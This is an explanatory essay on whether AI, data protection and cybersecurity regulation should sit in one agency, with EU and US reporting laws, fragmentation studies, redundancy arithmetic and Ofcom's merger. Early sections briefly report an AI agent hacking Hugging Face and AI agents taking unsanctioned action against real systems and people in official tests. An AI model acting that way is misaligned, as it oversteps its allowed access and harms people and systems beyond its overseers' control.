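# Should one agency regulate AI, data protection and cybersecurity?

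## The three kinds of regulation and the ways to assign them

Most governments regulate personal data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) through separate public bodies, under laws written years apart. A data protection authority is an independent body that enforces the law on personal data, which is information about identifiable people. A cybersecurity agency helps organisations defend their computer systems, and in some countries it also enforces security duties. AI regulators, which are newer, check how companies manage the risks of AI systems, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them).

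These bodies deal with many of the same companies and sometimes with the same event. In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Such an event is both a cyberattack and an AI malfunction, and it is also a data breach if the intruder reaches customer records. Governments therefore have to decide whether to assign this work to one agency, to several, or to several with a legal duty to cooperate.

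### What the regulators do all day

Casework fills much of a data protection authority's year. In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) took in 16,160 new cases from individuals and 6,521 valid breach notifications, almost half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. It finished four large inquiries and imposed fines of just over €530 million, nearly all of it on TikTok for sending European users' data to China. It fined Ireland's own Department of Social Protection €550,000 over the face-matching system behind a public services card. A regulator that took orders from a ministry would find it hard to fine one, which helps explain why data protection law requires independence, the protection of a regulator's decisions, budget and leadership from direction by government or industry.

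The authorities also give a lot of advice. The Irish authority commented on more than 77 pieces of proposed legislation in 2025, and its British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), answered 276,401 telephone calls in 2025/26, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. Fines can take a long time to become final. Of the £33.8 million the ICO imposed that year, £18.3 million was still under appeal in July, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

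A cybersecurity agency has a different relationship with the organisations it deals with, because most of them are victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and it publishes guidance, supplies defensive tools and responds to attacks. Its incident brochure offers organisations free and confidential advice and states, "We are not a regulator". When an organisation reports a significant incident, the NCSC assigns a lead to work with it directly. The agency often learns of an attack before the victim does and contacts the victim first. It handled 429 incidents in the year covered by its 2025 review, 204 of them "nationally significant", according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*.

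Other cybersecurity authorities do regulate. They set security duties for organisations such as hospitals and power companies, inspect them, and require incident reports, which notify an authority of a breach, attack or serious malfunction. Data protection authorities receive many reports about the same attacks. The ICO recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, a quarterly record and about 30% of all the data security incidents it logged (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*).

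The clearest example of an AI regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies that build the most advanced models must tell it about them, and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with technical talks with the company. If talks are not enough, it can demand information, test the model, order the company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model taken off the market. Stan reported that the Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026.

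Testing of this sort can find problems that no complaint would reveal. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them, recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites the episode. Much of AI regulation is more ordinary, though. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan among the high-risk uses. Checking such software means reading documentation and asking whether anyone has tested for errors.

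### The laws behind the jobs

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority. The NIS2 Directive, the main cybersecurity law, requires each state to name authorities that supervise security in important sectors. The AI Act of 2024 created the AI regulators.

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

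| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
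| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, the EU's AI regulators can act on banned practices, transparency and general-purpose models. They have no enforcement record on high-risk uses and will not start one for another year. Those uses are where AI law will overlap most with the everyday work of data protection authorities.

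The United States has no general federal data protection law. The Federal Trade Commission polices privacy through its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and several states have their own privacy laws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress established in 2018, mainly advises and assists. The country also has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues note that neither category has a direct equivalent in the EU's rules.

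In the United Kingdom, the ICO enforces the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. It is becoming a new body, the Information Commission, as its *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer’s foreword* describes. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 impose security duties on essential services, and sector regulators, not the NCSC, enforce them. The UK has left AI largely to existing regulators.

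That last choice is common. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI have mandates older than the technology. For most governments, then, the practical question is which existing agency should regulate AI and how that will affect its other work.

### The range of arrangements

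Ireland faced this choice when it had to name authorities for the AI Act. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, set out three options for the Irish government: a central AI authority, several sector regulators, or a formal cooperation forum between digital regulators. They thought a central authority could build up expertise in one place and give companies a single point of contact. Sector regulators would know more about products such as medical devices or lifts, but would be harder to coordinate.

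There are more ways to assign regulation when it covers data protection and cybersecurity as well as AI. Consolidation, or a merger, moves the functions of two or more regulators into one agency. A split divides one agency's functions between two or more agencies. Fragmentation means that several agencies regulate the same subject. A coordination forum is a standing body in which separate regulators share information and align guidance while each keeps its own powers.

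| Arrangement | How it works | Who settles a case that touches two fields |
|---|---|---|
| One agency for all three fields | A single body holds the data, security and AI powers | The agency's leadership |
| Two fields together | For example, the data protection authority also regulates AI, and cybersecurity stays apart | The leadership for the joined fields; negotiation for the other |
| Separate agencies with a lead authority | Each keeps its powers, but the law names one to direct shared cases | The lead authority |
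| Separate agencies with a coordination forum | Staff meet regularly, share information and align guidance | The agencies, if they can agree |
| Separate agencies with no formal link | Staff cooperate when they choose to | Nobody, unless the dispute reaches a court |

Real systems mix these. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the AI Act's bans and transparency rules, with the Supervisor covering AI that the EU's own institutions use. The Supervisor is also the data protection authority for those institutions, so the EU has already combined AI and data protection regulation for them.

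Merging regulators is different from merging laws, although politicians often promote both as simplification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to merge five data laws into two, and to let companies satisfy several laws by reporting a cyber incident once, through a single entry point. Its *Digital Package* states that the entry point would not change which authorities receive the reports, and that the EU cybersecurity agency running it would not gain access to their contents unless the relevant law allowed it. Conversely, a government could merge its data protection and cybersecurity regulators but leave the new agency applying two statutes with different definitions, deadlines and penalties.

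A merger can also combine the regulation of one field across regions. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*). This moves work from national authorities to an EU body, but leaves AI regulation as separate from data protection and cybersecurity as before. If the change goes well, it will be evidence for centralising AI oversight across countries, but it will provide very little evidence on whether a national AI regulator should absorb the data protection authority.

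### Four effects to weigh

Most people who propose a merger have better coordination in mind. They want regulators to share what they know, and not to ask a company for the same documents twice or give it contradictory orders. In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments design regulatory agencies, Carrigan and Poole (2015) find that combining missions can bring these gains and end turf wars. But they add that agencies with several missions often build internal walls to stop the missions from interfering with each other, and these walls can cancel the gains.

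The interference comes from mission conflict, where doing one assigned job well makes another harder. Over time it can produce mission drift, a lasting shift of attention and resources from one assigned mission to another. Drift can also happen without conflict. An agency with tens of thousands of complaints to answer, each easy to count once closed, has an obvious reason to move staff from slow work such as model testing, even if everyone there thinks the testing matters. Carrigan and Poole call an agency's leeway in ranking its goals "priority goal ambiguity". They call it "goal displacement" when an agency favours activities that are easy to complete or measure over those that serve its purpose.

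Capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. It may be present from the day an agency opens or develop over the years. Having a single agency could raise or lower the risk, because it gives lobbyists one very powerful target, while several small agencies may each be easier to overwhelm. Industry can also capture politicians, in which case, Carrigan and Poole note, an independent agency can offer some protection.

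Expertise is the specialised knowledge that an agency's staff can apply to a case. It includes technical skill, such as knowing how to test a model, and experience of a sector and the law. A merger can pool scarce staff, so that one team of engineers serves all three fields. It can also put specialists under managers who do not understand their work, or push them to leave.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

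Ideally one would compare agencies before and after a reorganisation to see which of the four effects appeared, but the timing makes this difficult because governments tend to reorganise regulators after something has gone badly wrong. For example, the US government dissolved its oil and gas regulator, the Minerals Management Service, soon after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, partly on the theory that fees from industry had led to the agency's capture. Carrigan and Poole point out that these fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so the agency stood to collect more by refusing permission to drill. The popular diagnosis behind the reorganisation may therefore have been wrong.

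Reforms made after a disaster tend to look successful whether or not they work. Suppose an industry has a 5% chance of a major disaster in any year, and the government splits the regulator after one occurs. Even if the split changes nothing, the chance of ten years without another disaster is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so more often than not the split would get credit for a decade of safety.

There is also a selection problem, because governments do not choose at random which agencies to change. Two regulators that already work well together are easier to merge than two that do not, so a merger may succeed because of that earlier relationship. An agency with few political allies may be easy to break up and also likely to struggle under any structure. Carrigan and Poole describe the design of regulators as the product of a political process whose participants may care little about how a policy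 works in practice. Mergers also differ in how much they change. If the staff of a merged agency keep their old buildings, computer systems and professional backgrounds, they may go on working as two separate agencies.

Central banks are easier to judge than regulators because anyone can look up the inflation rate. Good regulation often works by preventing harm, which is hard to measure, and the figures regulators publish mostly describe activity. In the UK, the ICO reported that data protection complaints rose by 81% in 2025/26, to 76,743, and that reported breaches rose by 40%. In Ireland, breach notifications fell by 16% in 2025 while cases from individuals rose by 45%, and the Data Protection Commission's chairperson said that many people had used AI to complain. These figures don't show whether personal data became safer in either country, so if one of them had merged its regulators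 the year before, both supporters and critics of the merger could have cited them.

Better evidence comes from comparing a reorganised agency with similar agencies that were not reorganised, or from studying changes whose timing was unrelated to performance, such as a government-wide round of cuts. Such studies are scarce. Most of the research that Carrigan and Poole review concerns agencies that regulate an industry and also do something else, such as leasing public land to the same firms. That research applies less closely to a merger of a data protection authority and an AI regulator, because both are regulators. It would apply more closely if the merger included a cybersecurity agency that helps the victims of attacks.

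## What it costs to divide one subject among several regulators

Companies feel the burden of divided regulation most directly when something goes wrong and they have to work out which authorities to tell. A hypothetical theft can help distinguish real conflicts between laws from repeated paperwork.

### One theft, five laws

Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco has a European headquarters in an EU country, customers in New York and revenue of several billion dollars a year. In January 2027 its security team discovers that an intruder has copied a few million conversations with its chatbot, along with the weights of its most advanced model. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a model does. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and try to remove the developer's safeguards.

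The conversations come under the GDPR. The company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It has to describe what happened, estimate how many people and records are affected, and set out the likely consequences and its response, though it can send missing details later. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages, so the breach almost certainly poses a high risk to some users, and the company must tell them too, without undue delay. Some of the conversations will belong to business customers that use the chatbot for their own staff or clients. The company must alert those businesses, and each then has its own 72 hours to notify an authority. One theft could therefore lead to hundreds of notices to authorities across Europe.

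These rules may soon change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced a negotiating position on simpler reporting of data breaches and cyber incidents (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The plans would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies must notify, but they had not changed any obligations by early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

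It is harder to tell whether NIS2 applies. The directive covers listed sectors, which include cloud computing but not AI development. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider. If it does, it must send the national cybersecurity authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Because the 24-hour deadline is the shortest of all, the company's lawyers would have to settle this disputed classification on the first day.

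The EU AI Act clearly covers the developer, since its model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. The company must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. The Act's general definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, so it fits a theft of model weights poorly. The voluntary code of practice for these models, however, treats such a theft as a reportable breach.

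That leaves the two American state laws written specifically for frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover this developer. But under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same words. Nobody has died or been hurt, so the company probably does not have to report the theft to either state.

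The other parts of the definition don't help much. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the model must have played a part, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A theft by an ordinary human would not meet that test, however valuable the weights. If the intruder were an autonomous AI agent, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and the losses passed $1 billion, the company that built the agent might have to report.

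Suppose instead that the thief uses the stolen model a month later and someone is hurt. The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Both states also have a 24-hour rule for a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, that rule does not cover the risk of death from stolen weights until someone has been hurt, because the theft is not a critical safety incident before then.

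| Law | Does it cover this theft? | Who must hear of it | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, because of the conversations | Data protection authority; users at high risk; business customers | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the others | Nature and scale of the breach, likely consequences, response |
| NIS2 | Only if the developer falls into a listed sector, such as cloud computing | National cybersecurity authority or incident response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Early warning, first assessment, final report |
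| EU AI Act | Yes, if the theft counts as a serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay | Account of the incident and possible corrective measures |
| SB 53 | Not unless it causes death or injury | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short plain statement, any link to internal use |
| RAISE Act | Not unless it causes death or injury | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Same four items as in California |

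Besides the five laws, every US state has its own law on telling residents about data breaches. Yet fragmentation can leave a company with too many reports to write about one half of an incident and too few about the other. The weights could do far more damage than the conversations, but the duties to report the loss of the weights are weaker and less certain. If the intruder had taken only the weights, the GDPR might not apply, and neither state would receive a report until somebody was injured.

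### Duplicate duties and contradictory ones

De Gregorio and Vicinanza's *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* distinguishes overlaps within one law, where several authorities enforce the same text, from overlaps between laws. The theft involves both. In New York, for example, the Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue a company for failing to send one. On 17 November 2026, the attorney general announced an AI unit for this work, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

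Most of the overlap between laws in this example is duplication. The data protection authority, the cybersecurity authority and the AI Office all ask when and how the intruder got in and what the company has done since. Writing this up three times is tedious and takes time from the people who should be fixing the vulnerability. The company can still comply with all three duties, and if it meets the shortest deadline, it can meet the others.

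Some of this apparent duplication is different work, though, because each regime requires its own assessment. Under the GDPR, the company has to judge the risk to people whose data it lost; under NIS2, the disruption and financial loss; for the AI Office, what a stranger could do with the model; and under the state laws, whether anybody has been hurt. A shared form would not replace these assessments. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, reports a similar concern about the EU's proposed single portal for incident reports, which could cut repeat submissions but may have limited effect while the underlying laws keep different thresholds and definitions.

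Regulators contradict each other when obeying one means disobeying another. Suppose the data protection authority orders the developer to warn users immediately, while a cybersecurity agency wants the developer to stay silent for a week so that it can watch the intruder. Or suppose one regulator orders the company to delete conversations it should never have kept, and another orders it to preserve them as evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes a similar conflict in company takeovers, where one agency may demand disclosure and another confidentiality. A company can't resolve such a conflict by hiring more staff. Either the two agencies have to agree, or somebody with authority over both demands has to choose between them.

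Legislators can reduce duplication without merging agencies. The RAISE Act lets New York's office accept reports made under a federal law that is at least roughly as strict, provided the company sends the state a copy. This applies only to federal rules, so a report to California does not count. The Act's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies, but it is not required to.

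### What fragmentation costs companies

One company's experience can't show whether dividing a subject among regulators matters across an economy. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) tried to measure this for the United States. They started with the Federal Register, the federal government's daily journal, where agencies publish proposed rules, final rules and notices of things like hearings and enforcement actions. According to a 2022 draft of the study, they collected the full text of these documents from 1994 to 2019. Final rules made up only 32% of the words, so a study of final rules alone would have missed most of what the agencies were doing.

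Software then sorted the text into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together, with no topics defined in advance. One topic had "habitat", "population" and "area" among its leading words. Because each document names the agency that wrote it, the researchers could calculate each agency's share of the government's activity on a topic.

Their measure of fragmentation is related to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Take each agency's share of the activity on a topic, square it, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1:

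fragmentation = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If one agency does everything, its share is 1 and the score is 0. If three agencies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.62. The score can be read as the probability that two randomly chosen pieces of the topic fall under different agencies.

Merging the two smaller agencies leaves two agencies with 50% each, and the score falls to 0.50. A merger lowers the score by twice the product of the two agencies' shares, here 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. Merging the two largest agencies instead would lower it by 0.30, to 0.32. So a government that merges a few tiny regulators will barely change the score, even if it halves the number of agencies.

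A company's score depends on its business. For each topic, the researchers multiplied the share of words devoted to it in the company's annual report by the topic's fragmentation, then added up the results. If a company devotes 60% of its report to the topic above and 40% to one with a score of 0.10, its score is 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.41. Merging the two smaller agencies would lower the score to 0.34 without repealing any rules.

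To check these scores, the draft compared them with Federal Register documents that mention companies and found, as expected, that more agencies mentioned companies with high scores than those with low scores. According to an executive summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation*, one of the most fragmented topics was government procurement from small businesses, which several dozen agencies handled. The least fragmented topic was the regulation of investment companies.

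The published study found that regulatory fragmentation raised companies' costs and lowered their productivity, profitability and growth. Fewer new firms entered industries with more fragmented regulation, and small firms were more likely to leave them. The last result is plausible because a large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more revenue than a small one can. Some incumbents may therefore be better off with a fragmented system than their complaints suggest, because the burden keeps out competitors.

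These findings may make fragmentation look more harmful than it is, because regulators weren't assigned to companies at random and a company in trouble may attract several agencies at once. In the draft, the researchers controlled for the volume of regulation, company size and the number of business lines, dropped companies that had grown or shrunk by more than 20%, and compared companies within the same industry and year. These precautions address the most obvious alternative explanations but may not address all of them, because companies write their own annual reports, and a company with a regulatory problem is likely to write more about it. The results are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a government deciding whether a merger is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect in its own country and field, which an average across American industry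 can't supply.

The study's findings on documents that agencies wrote together matter most for the choice between merging agencies and coordinating them. Agencies that sign the same text have presumably agreed on what it requires, so the text is unlikely to contradict itself. In the draft, all the harmful effects were significantly weaker when agencies wrote documents together. The researchers concluded that inconsistent requirements cost companies more than redundant ones, though both are costly. This is some of the best evidence that separate agencies can remove much of the burden by agreeing on their rules. A University of Hong Kong summary of the study reaches the same conclusion and recommends mandatory coordination and jointly written rules.

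Fragmentation may arise partly from career incentives. According to the executive summary, individual regulators were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into topics outside its core expertise. If careers reward expansion, agencies will keep moving into each other's areas after any reorganisation. AI is an attractive subject for ambitious officials in almost any agency, so a government that merges two agencies may find a third moving into AI.

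The study's main limitation is that it measures costs to companies but not how many frauds, accidents or data breaches a second agency prevented. Lower profits might come from pointless paperwork or from a second regulator catching violations that the first had let pass, and a company's accounts would look the same in either case. Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that their results are not "a conclusive piece of evidence on the efficacy of federal regulations".

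They tested one theory that companies would gain from having several regulators. A company might lobby whichever agency it can influence most easily, or follow whichever rules are loosest, and the agencies might compete to be lenient. If that had been the main effect, companies under fragmented regulation would have had lower costs and higher profits. Instead, their costs were higher and their profits were lower. Some industries may still benefit in this way, but the average could hide it.

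### What a count of regulators can and can't tell

European critics of fragmented regulation tend to rely on counts of laws and regulators. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) counted 171 digital laws in the EU, up from about 20 in 2010, and 315 bodies with 597 mandates between them at EU level alone. They also cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which counted 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU and its member states.

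These counts do not measure the same thing. Draghi's includes national regulators and is still lower than a count of EU-level bodies alone, so the two must use very different definitions. The 597 mandates that Zenner and Koomen count cover governance and implementation as well as enforcement. The European Commission holds roughly 200 of them, but only 18 of those are for enforcement, and they cover 12 of the 171 laws. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026), an opinion piece Zenner and Koomen published two weeks later, says that the 315 bodies enforce the 171 laws, which is a much stronger claim than their paper supports. More bodies also do not always mean more burden, since an expert group that meets twice a year to discuss technical standards burdens no one.

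The American formula makes the problem with counting clearer. If one of 315 bodies did 90% of the work on a subject and the other 314 shared the rest equally, the fragmentation score would be about 0.19. Three bodies with equal shares would score 0.67. Companies might well find the three harder to deal with than the 315, because any of the three could be the one that matters.

It is more useful to count the authorities that can give orders to one company about one product. Zenner and Koomen give the example of TikTok's recommender system, which picks the videos each user sees. It has to comply with four EU laws at once, covering online platforms, personal data, audiovisual media and AI, and each law has its own oversight arrangements. Four is far fewer than 315, but complying with all four is still a real burden. The count also doesn't show whether the four sets of demands conflict, or whether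 users are worse off for having four sets of officials protecting them.

Some of the problems that people blame on fragmentation have other causes. Zenner and Koomen report that Germany's data protection authorities imposed 416 fines in 2024, against 281 in Spain and 140 in Italy, while a dozen countries imposed fewer than ten each. All of them were enforcing the same law, the GDPR. Merging each country's data protection authority with its AI regulator would not reduce that difference and might widen it where the authority is already short of staff. Teams within a single institution can also fail to work together. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission's AI Office and its teams for online platforms and digital markets have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

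### The case for overlap

There is also an old argument that governments should sometimes want agencies to overlap. Engineers put two independent brake circuits in a car because one may fail, and in 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that public administration could use redundancy in the same way. If two agencies have the same job, one may catch a problem that the other misses.

Suppose a regulator catches 70% of dangerous faults in the AI systems it inspects, and a second, equally good regulator inspects the same systems independently. A fault escapes both only if the first misses it (30%) and the second misses it too (30% of those), so 9% escape and 91% are caught. To get the same result from one agency, the government would have to cut the share of faults it misses from 30% to 9%, which may be impossible however much it spends. A third such regulator would raise the total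 caught to 97.3%, so most of the benefit of adding regulators comes from the second.

If two agencies each catch 70% of faults, together they catch 91%, but only if they miss faults independently. Suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to both, because they use the same test software or hired their engineers from the same few companies. Each agency can still catch 70% of all faults by finding 87.5% of the visible ones, but together they catch only about 79%. The second agency then adds nine percentage points instead of twenty-one. A second regulator therefore adds more when its methods differ from the first's, so a data protection lawyer and a security engineer who examine the same system may overlap usefully. De Gregorio and Vicinanza also grant that overlap can bring in different perspectives and values, though they worry more about its drawbacks.

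The other difficulty is incentives, which Michael Ting, also a political scientist, included in a formal theory of redundancy in 2003. If officials know that another agency is checking the same thing, they may put in less effort and rely on it to catch what they miss. If each agency's detection rate falls from 70% to 50%, the two together catch 75%, only slightly more than one agency would at 70%. If each rate falls below about 45%, the two catch less than the single agency would have, at twice the cost. Detection rates can also fall without any drop in effort if a government creates the second agency by taking half the staff of the first.

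Redundancy also increases false alarms. If two regulators each wrongly object to 10% of harmless products, independently of each other, and either can block a release, together they will block 19%. This hurts companies, and the harm would show up in a study like Kalmenovitz and colleagues', while the additional faults caught would not. Whether a second check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It is probably a waste of time for judging whether a website's cookie banner is clear enough, but it seems worth a few unnecessary delays when the question is whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

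However, two regulators can back each other up only if they look for the same fault, and much of the overlap in digital regulation does not work that way. In the invented theft, the data protection authority will examine what happened to the conversations, and the AI Office will examine what someone could do with the weights. Neither is likely to notice the other's mistakes. Dividing the work like this can also leave gaps that each regulator assumes the other has covered, as with the two state laws that do not apply to stolen weights until someone is hurt.

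The five laws also share a weakness, which is that every notice in the table comes from the developer. If the developer's security team has an 80% chance of noticing such a theft, the authorities have at most an 80% chance of learning about it from these notices, however many authorities receive them. They could learn of more thefts from sources that do not depend on the company, such as a whistleblower or a cybersecurity agency that detects attacks itself, as Britain's NCSC often does.

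## What mergers have gained in coordination, and what they cost to carry out

In the example of the stolen chatbot conversations, a data protection authority might want the developer to warn its users at once, while a cybersecurity agency might want it to say nothing for a week. The most obvious way to give someone authority over both agencies is to merge them.

### How a merger should help

Suppose the government had merged them with the AI regulator before the theft. The developer sends one report, and one official opens a file on the case. The engineers investigating how the intruder got in add their findings to that file. If the law lets them share those findings, the lawyers assessing the lost conversations can read them the same afternoon without asking the company again. If the engineers want to keep the theft quiet and the lawyers want to issue a warning, the head of the agency decides,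 and the developer receives a single order. If the case needs six engineers for a month, the head can move them from a less busy inquiry because one budget covers all the salaries, whereas separate agencies would have to negotiate a loan of staff.

Economists have made a similar case for merging the supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets. By the end of 2004, 29 agencies worldwide supervised all three, and one of them, Britain's Financial Services Authority, had replaced ten predecessors. *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006), by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Čihák and Podpiera, lists further advantages. Separate supervisors may relax their rules to attract firms, and a financial group may sell a product through whichever of its subsidiaries faces the weakest oversight. A single supervisor removes some of those temptations. It can also afford technology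 and specialists that small agencies could not, and it cannot blame another supervisor when something goes wrong.

### Disputes that move indoors

The quickest way to merge agencies is to make each one a division under a new overall head, while keeping its director, computer system and statute. The lawyers and engineers then still keep separate files. Čihák and Podpiera expect only small gains from putting supervisors "under one roof" without changing the organisation or the rules they enforce. The European Commission's AI Office and platform teams have struggled to coordinate even though they already belong to the same institution.

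Such a merger changes who can see a dispute. When two agencies disagree, they tend to leave a public record, such as conflicting guidance, a statement or a court case. Journalists can ask each for its side, and a parliamentary committee can question both heads. Inside one agency, two directors settle the same dispute in a meeting, and outsiders see only the resulting order. If the data protection side lost nine such meetings out of ten, the public might never find out, since the losing staff could hardly complain without criticising their own employer. The regulated company benefits from having one order to obey, but a drop in public disputes after a merger is weak evidence that the agency has become better at weighing the interests involved.

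The head of a merged agency can also settle only the disputes that reach them. Čihák and Podpiera warn that the managers of a very broad agency may not understand everything it does and would then depend on whichever division explains its position best.

### Five regulators become Ofcom

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, is an unusually well-documented merger. The auditors who examine public spending for Parliament studied it twice, first in the National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006). The government announced the merger in December 2000, mainly because broadcasting and telecommunications were converging and people would soon be watching television on their phones. It was also concerned that some of the existing regulators cooperated poorly, for example on the technology that controls access to pay television. Five regulators went into the new body:

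| Regulator | Main work | Budget in 2002-03 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiocommunications Agency | Managing the civilian radio spectrum | £71.5m | 580 |
| Independent Television Commission | Licensing commercial television | £20.1m | 180 |
| Oftel | Regulating telecommunications | £18.0m | 234 |
| Radio Authority | Licensing commercial radio | £4.8m | 47 |
| Broadcasting Standards Commission | Standards and fairness in broadcasting | £3.9m | 21 |

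The Radiocommunications Agency, which managed the airwaves, supplied more than half of the staff and 60% of the money, so in practice four smaller regulators joined a large one.

Ofcom opened on 29 December 2003, three years after the announcement and about five months later than planned. It had no chairman until the summer of 2002 and no chief executive until January 2003. Before they arrived, civil servants, a committee of the heads of the five old regulators and a team of seconded staff shared the planning, and it was often unclear who could decide what. Consultants produced a detailed design, including job specifications, for about £4.5 million, but the new chief executive had a different vision and reopened much of it. Parliament saved some time by passing a short law in March 2002 that created Ofcom and let it hire and spend money while members were still debating its powers.

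The government's impact assessment for the merger that created Ofcom put the preparatory costs at £5 million and did not estimate the rest. The auditors traced £79.3 million, about two-thirds of what the five original regulators spent in a year. The largest items were £18.5 million for buildings that Ofcom inherited and did not use, £15.5 million of capital spending, £12.6 million in professional fees and £9.7 million for redundancies. Broadcasters, phone companies and other licence holders paid for much of this, because Ofcom covered its start-up costs with a government loan and repaid it from their fees. The total excludes the time staff spent winding down their old agencies, which nobody recorded.

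Whether Ofcom then saved money depends on how its costs are compared with those of the five regulators it replaced. The auditors projected what the five would have cost if they had continued, and added about £14 million a year to make the figures comparable. Roughly £8 million of that was for value added tax, which Ofcom had to pay and three of its predecessors could reclaim. The rest was for inflation and new duties.

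| Year | Five regulators, projected | Five regulators, adjusted | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004-05 | £125m | £139m | £122m |
| 2005-06 | £128m | £142m | £129m |
| 2006-07 (forecast) | £132m | £146m | £130m |

The adjustments are reasonable, since tax that Ofcom pays goes back to the government. But they account for nearly all of the saving, and a licence holder looking at Ofcom's actual spending would have seen little change. With savings of £13 million to £17 million a year, the merger would take five or six years to pay for itself.

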